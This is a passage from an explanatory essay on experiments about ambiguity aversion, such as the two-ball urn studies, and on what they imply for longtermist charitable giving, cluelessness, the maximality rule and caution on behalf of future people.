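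Later studies found a looser connection between mistakes about compound risks and attitudes to ambiguity. In Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido's *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* (2015), almost a quarter of those who handled compound risks correctly were not neutral about ambiguity. The people in that quarter all came from the more mathematically skilled part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most students and policymakers handled compound lotteries correctly when the numbers were simple enough. Confusion about odds therefore can't explain all ambiguity aversion, but it may still matter when the odds are more complicated, as with an urn that has 101 possible contents.

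Other experiments also show people accepting worse odds to avoid an unknown urn. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang used a risky urn with 49 white balls out of 100 and an ambiguous urn of green and yellow balls. Subjects had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result of two sample draws from the ambiguous urn. The most common plan was to bet on the drawn colour if both balls matched, and otherwise on white. A better plan is to bet on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green. These two results are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so the plan wins half the time when the sample is mixed, against 49% for white. Of 27 subjects, 18 chose plans that were worse than an available alternative in this way. The experiment was very small, but Kuzmics and colleagues also cite a larger set of related two-ball treatments by Yang and Yao, in which 27% to 52%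 of subjects violated the predictions of the standard theories.

Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, gives another reason to be careful about the word "aversion", suggesting that people may avoid ambiguous bets partly because they wrongly think them riskier. If a bet pays either $1 or nothing, and a person's average estimate of the chance of winning is μ, the variance of the payment is μ(1 − μ), however unsure they are about the chance. A known 50% chance and a chance that is equally likely to be 20% or 80% therefore have the same variance, 0.25, which Whelan finds surprises people. The mistake would be worse for AA, because an average chance of 67% gives a higher expected payment and a lower variance than R. The argument assumes that people can average over the possible chances, which some defenders of ambiguity aversion deny.

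In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyse the choices of 154 people who each divided money between three assets 50 times. Two of the assets had unknown odds of paying out. On average, these people were only mildly averse to ambiguity, and their choices were about as consistent as those of another group who knew all the odds. But only one of the 154 made choices that fully fitted a preference for better odds over worse ones when the odds are known. Dembo and colleagues warn that studies can mistake such basic inconsistency for an attitude to ambiguity. The same problem could affect the two-ball results.

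Jabarian and Lazarus paid participants for randomly chosen decisions, which may have led them to underestimate ordinary ambiguity aversion. Dembo and colleagues cite a finding by Baillon, Halevy and Li that this payment method roughly halves measured ambiguity aversion, because some people treat the random choice as a hedge.

No independent team appears to have repeated the two-ball experiment. The latest version of the paper is Jabarian and Lazarus's 2023 CESifo working paper, which doesn't seem to have been published in a journal. Its appendix has a placeholder where the drop-out rate should be.

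### Can an experiment show that a choice is rational?

A survey of people's choices can refute a theory of how they behave, but it can't show by itself how they should behave, because most people can make the same mistake. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) check whether people still make the choice after thinking it through, a test that goes back to Ellsberg's doctoral thesis.

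Their subjects could bet on white from the urn with 49 white balls, or on green or yellow from the ambiguous urn. Some could also let a coin toss choose between green and yellow. The coin-toss bet wins exactly half the time, so it is better than white. Before choosing, some subjects watched two short videos, one giving the argument for the coin toss and the other giving the ambiguity-averse player's reply.

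When the coin was available, the videos reduced the share betting on white from 37% to 23%. Without the coin, white was not clearly a worse bet, and the share betting on it rose from 45% to 58%, although the change in choices was not statistically significant. This suggests that people who understand the situation better are less willing to take worse odds but still show ordinary ambiguity aversion. It also counts against the claim that misunderstanding has little to do with the two-ball result. Jabarian and Lazarus respond that subjects may have inferred from the videos what the experimenters wanted, or that the two-ball gamble may be easier to understand. Kuzmics and colleagues included the second video partly to guard against the first possibility.

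Jabarian and Lazarus avoided that problem by giving no explanation, but this meant none of their 708 subjects saw the argument that AA can't have worse than even odds. We don't know how many would still have paid more for RR after seeing it. Those who did would pass the reflection test, though a critic could still reasonably say they were wrong.

Jabarian suggests that planners should take their attitude to uncertainty from the public. A planner who relied on these certainty equivalents could mistake people's trouble with a complicated gamble for a considered wish for caution.

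## What follows for longtermist priorities and cluelessness

Jabarian has written little about the far future. The table of contents of Jabarian's philosophy thesis has an entry on a climate dilemma between generations, but none on longtermism or cluelessness. The dilemma is a question in a survey of Americans' values. The two-ball gamble appears separately, among the survey's questions about bets for money.

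Jabarian's work on uncertainty about values is closer to long-run policy. In *Decision under normative uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2022) study people who are unsure about both the facts and what is valuable. They show that the most popular advice, to maximise expected value, has several versions that can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a policy will give future people a well-being of either 0 or 100, at even odds, and the government considers two moral views equally likely to be right. One view values the policy at its average, 50, while the other is cautious and values it at 30. The "ex ante" version of the advice averages these two values, which gives 40. The "ex post" version averages the values of the final outcomes and ignores the second view's caution, which gives 50. A safe policy worth 45 on both views is therefore better than the risky policy under the ex ante version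 but worse under the ex post version. A chapter of the philosophy thesis defends the ex ante version.

The last chapter of *The Economics Of Moral Uncertainty* applies a model called NICERIU to climate policy. The model combines people's differing worldviews about welfare and about uncertain inequality into a single measure of how good a policy is. Jabarian calibrated it with a sample of 500 Americans. When every worldview has equal weight, the best tax policy is close to the one a particular worldview recommends. Climate policy affects future generations, but the uncertainty the model adds is about inequality, and this is a different problem from cluelessness.

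The two-ball papers argue from medicine and urns, so their lessons for longtermists are a matter of inference.

### Splitting a donation

Longtermists often recommend giving everything to the project with the highest expected value. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) argues that ambiguity aversion can be a good reason to split the money between projects instead.

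Buchak's donor has $200 for two charities, A and B. Every $100 does either one unit of good or two, depending on whether the charity's approach works. Suppose the chance that A's approach works is either 25% or 75%, and the same is true of B. The donor also knows that the two chances add up to 100%, perhaps because the charities rely on opposing scientific theories. Then:

- giving everything to A has an expected value of 2.5 units if A's chance is 25%, and 3.5 if it is 75%;
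- giving $100 to each has an expected value of exactly 3 units in both cases.

Under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.6, giving everything to A is worth 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.9 units, so the donor should split the money between the two charities. Splitting can be better even if one charity is slightly worse than the other.

Splitting the donation helps only because A's chance is high when B's is low. If both chances could be 25% at once, the split would also be worth between 2.5 and 3.5 units, and the donor would gain nothing from it. The donor's best choice also depends on where other people give. If everyone else gives to A, a donor who is cautious about the overall result should give the whole $200 to B.

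Buchak then compares a health programme that does a small amount of good for certain with "existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, which slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the health programme adds 1 unit of value, the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and the campaign lowers its chance by somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The campaign is then worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units. At α = 0.6, the ambiguity-averse donor values it at 0.9 units, less than the health programme's 1, and so chooses the health programme.

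But another kind of caution gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. It favours the campaign, because the campaign does good by preventing the worst outcome. A donor who is cautious in both ways could choose either programme, depending on which attitude is stronger. Buchak also assumes that the programmes do equally well on average. If the campaign's average effect were ten times larger, only a donor with a very high α would still choose the health programme, and only if the campaign might achieve almost nothing.

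### Caution about the world or about one's own contribution

In Buchak's comparison, the campaign's effect is ambiguous but the chance of catastrophe without it is not. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out that the risk of human extinction is itself extremely ambiguous. A cautious donor therefore has to decide whether to be cautious about how good the world will be or about how much difference their own donation makes.

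Suppose the future is worth 100 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that it goes well is either 0.2 or 0.8, and nobody knows which. A donor can fund aid, which adds 1 for sure, or a long-term project that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.25 but has no effect if it is already 0.8. The expected total values are:

| Option | If the chance is 0.2 | If the chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 80 |
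| Aid | 21 | 81 |
| Long-term project | 25 | 80 |

A donor who applies the maxmin rule to total value compares the lowest totals, 25 for the project and 21 for aid, and funds the project. A donor who applies the same rule to the difference they make subtracts the first row from the others. Aid makes a difference of 1 in both columns, while the project makes a difference of 5 or 0. The lowest differences are 1 for aid and 0 for the project, so this donor funds aid.

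Ambiguity aversion can therefore support either side of the argument about longtermism. Less extreme caution also reduces the conflict, since the Hurwicz rule favours the project under both ways of counting for any α between 0.2 and 0.8.

Caution about total value favours the long-term project here because the project works when the outlook is bad, but such caution doesn't always favour long-term projects. If the project instead raised 0.8 to 0.85 and did nothing at 0.2, its lowest total would be 20, against 21 for aid, so the maxmin rule would favour aid.

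The case for splitting depends on the same choice. Greaves and colleagues describe Catalina, who can build relationships with two political parties before an election. Afterwards, she can improve the nation's welfare in proportion to how strong her relationship with the winner is. If Catalina is cautious about her own influence, she will court both parties, but if she is cautious about how well the country does, she has reason to concentrate on the party that would otherwise govern worse.

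Greaves and colleagues argue that caution about the difference one makes oneself is not pure benevolence, because a group of people who are cautious in this way can make choices that are certain to leave the world worse off. In their example, two donors bet on a ball from the same pair of urns, one known and one ambiguous, and one donor wins on black while the other wins on red. A win saves 10 lives on the known urn and, say, the equivalent of 10.5 on the ambiguous one. If the chance of black in the ambiguous urn is between 40% and 60%, a donor with α above about 0.62 will bet on the known urn. If both donors do so, exactly one wins and 10 lives are saved. If both had chosen the ambiguous urn, exactly one would still have won, but the win would have been worth 10.5.

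This is the kind of loss that Jabarian was looking for in the two-ball case. The Hurwicz rule avoids it when one doctor compares AA with RR, but not when two donors each look only at their own bet. The doctor is also supposed to care about how Ann's life goes, whoever gets the credit, so the closer parallel for a longtermist is caution about total value. Greaves and colleagues don't say that caution about the difference one makes oneself is immoral. Someone may want to make a difference because it gives their life meaning, which could be a good reason but not a benevolent one.

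### What the two-ball argument can say about long-term projects

If the project instead adds 0.05 to the chance of a good future in both cases, its total value is 25 or 85, against 21 or 81 for aid. This is the longtermist version of AA with Jabarian's payoffs. Nobody knows the odds, but the project is better whichever odds are right. Both kinds of cautious donor should fund it, and anyone who refuses just because the odds are unknown is making a mistake. If donors are like the subjects of the 2022 experiment, some will refuse anyway, perhaps because the comparison is hard to think about.

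Few real projects come with such a guarantee. In the original example, the project is better than aid if the chance is 0.2 and worse if it is 0.8. A donor who can't say which chance is more likely faces a small-scale case of cluelessness, because they also can't say which option has the higher expected value.

Only some kinds of ignorance about the future cause this trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of choosing which hand to use to pick up a pen. One choice may, through a long chain of events, lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, but there is no evidence about which, so it seems reasonable to treat the possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it.

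### The maximality rule

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) asks what a donor should do in the complex case. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set P. In the original example, this rule permits both aid and the project. It forbids doing nothing, which is worse than aid in both columns.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice that looks easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an experience for a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation, by a 2018 estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The argument that a donor may still choose Make-A-Wish goes as follows:

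1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about these effects is too thin and conflicting to support precise probabilities, so the donor should use a set of them.
3. The set is wide enough to include at least one probability on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
4. By the maximality rule, giving to Make-A-Wish is permissible.

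The first step relies on how many people could live in the future. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The malaria charity could easily raise or lower that risk by some tiny amount. Saving children may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may produce more inventions but also do more damage to the environment.

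Mogensen doubts that funding work aimed directly at preventing extinction avoids the problem. Nobody can observe whether such work succeeds over thousands of years, and people's guesses about untested projects have a poor record even where someone can check them. If the work is expected to backfire under some probability function in P, the rule no longer requires anyone to fund it. Longtermists may still choose to fund it, but they can't tell other donors that they ought to.

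The third step is the weakest. Mogensen admits there is no proof that the set must be so wide and appeals to intuition instead. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings of effective altruists, but no convincing decision theory seems to support them without understating the uncertainty.

The rule has odd results of its own. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 80%. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so the rule lets a person turn down one and then the other. Like Jabarian's doctor who gives up on AA after one dose, this person makes two choices that look acceptable separately but together give a worse result.

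A stricter rule would permit an option only if it is best on at least one probability in P. This could rule out Make-A-Wish once there are more charities to choose from. If the malaria charity does harm by increasing the population, a family-planning charity should do more good than granting wishes. Mogensen replies that such a charity would need reliable evidence that it works and has no serious side effects, and it isn't obvious that any charity meets this standard. The stricter rule also forbids Ellsberg's preferences, which the maximality rule permits, so it is a poor choice for anyone who thinks ambiguity aversion is reasonable.

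### Where the two-ball argument runs out

With Jabarian's payoffs, AA is better than RR on every probability, so the maximality rule forbids RR. Even in the urn, this depends on the payoffs. If a cure were worth the same either way, AA and RR would be equally good when the urn is evenly split, so the rule as stated would permit RR. To forbid it, the rule would also have to exclude options that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse.

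In cases of cluelessness, some plausible probabilities favor one option and others favor the other, so neither version of the rule settles the choice. Showing that it is foolish to refuse AA therefore doesn't show whether it is foolish or right to refuse a long-term project that might backfire. The argument is useful mainly as a test that a donor can apply before rejecting a project because its odds are unknown. The donor can check whether the alternative is better under at least one plausible set of odds.

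The urn also makes this test unusually easy because the player can list all 101 possible mixtures, whereas a donor can't list everything that might happen in a thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares us to neolithic people, who would have lacked the concepts to ask the right questions about their effects on the twenty-first century. A project may look better on every probability the donor has thought of and still be worse on one they haven't. A common reply is to keep humanity's options open until we know more, but choosing which options to preserve requires some of the same predictions.

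Ambiguity aversion might offer a way out of cluelessness, because the maxmin and Hurwicz rules nearly always give a definite answer. In the example with aid and the project, the maxmin rule picks the project on total value, even though the project isn't better on every probability in P. But the answer depends heavily on which probabilities P contains. If we add one on which the project lowers the chance of a good future from 0.2 to 0.15, the project's lowest total falls to 15 and the rule picks aid. A clueless donor doesn't know whether to add that probability.

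Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, would avoid sets of probabilities. The donor instead makes a single best guess and considers how fragile it is, meaning how easily new evidence could change it. No feasible research would help in the pen case, so the donor can ignore the typhoons, but research might help a great deal in complex cases. A donor with one probability for each outcome can always compare expected values, and ambiguity aversion no longer affects the choice. Lewis accepts that a deeper problem would still seem to remain, and a ranking that the next study could reverse is not very reassuring.

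The debate continues. In 2026, *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invited essays on whether our unawareness of possible consequences leaves impartial altruists without guidance. It offered $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique of it.

### Caution on behalf of future people

Jabarian's objection to imposed caution may seem to transfer more easily. If a doctor shouldn't overrule Ann's willingness to accept unknown odds, perhaps our generation shouldn't impose its own caution on later ones. Buchak has defended a similar principle about risk, with a default for cases where we don't know people's attitudes. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm, which heat would cure, or a pulled muscle, which heat would make very painful. Ice would have a moderate result in either case. Buchak thinks we should use ice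 unless we know that the person would take the gamble on heat. By this default, we should also be very cautious for future people, since we don't know their attitudes.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded from this that a utilitarian who has to be sufficiently cautious might prefer that humanity die out soon, because its survival is a gamble that could go very badly.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respecting people's attitudes is hard to combine with maximising total welfare. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss raises the total from 10 to 11 however the coin lands. But if each person counts a 50% chance of a gain as only a quarter of that gain, each values the toss at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Respecting their attitudes therefore means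 refusing a toss that would maximise the total. Pettigrew's argument applies caution to the total, so Mogensen says that respect for individuals can't justify that caution.

The far future raises a further difficulty because our choices affect who will exist. A person who exists in only some of the possible outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't work out what the whole gamble is worth to them. We could count non-existence as a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist have a level of welfare at all. We could also consider only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out nearly everyone in the far future.

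Mogensen's paper is about risk, but the second difficulty applies to ambiguity too. The Hurwicz rule uses a person's expected welfare under each probability in P, which requires a level of welfare in every outcome. The doctor can ask Ann how she feels about unknown odds, and Ann will exist whichever medicine she gets. Jabarian's objection therefore works well for patients and for citizens alive today, but it gives little guidance about people whose existence depends on what we choose.
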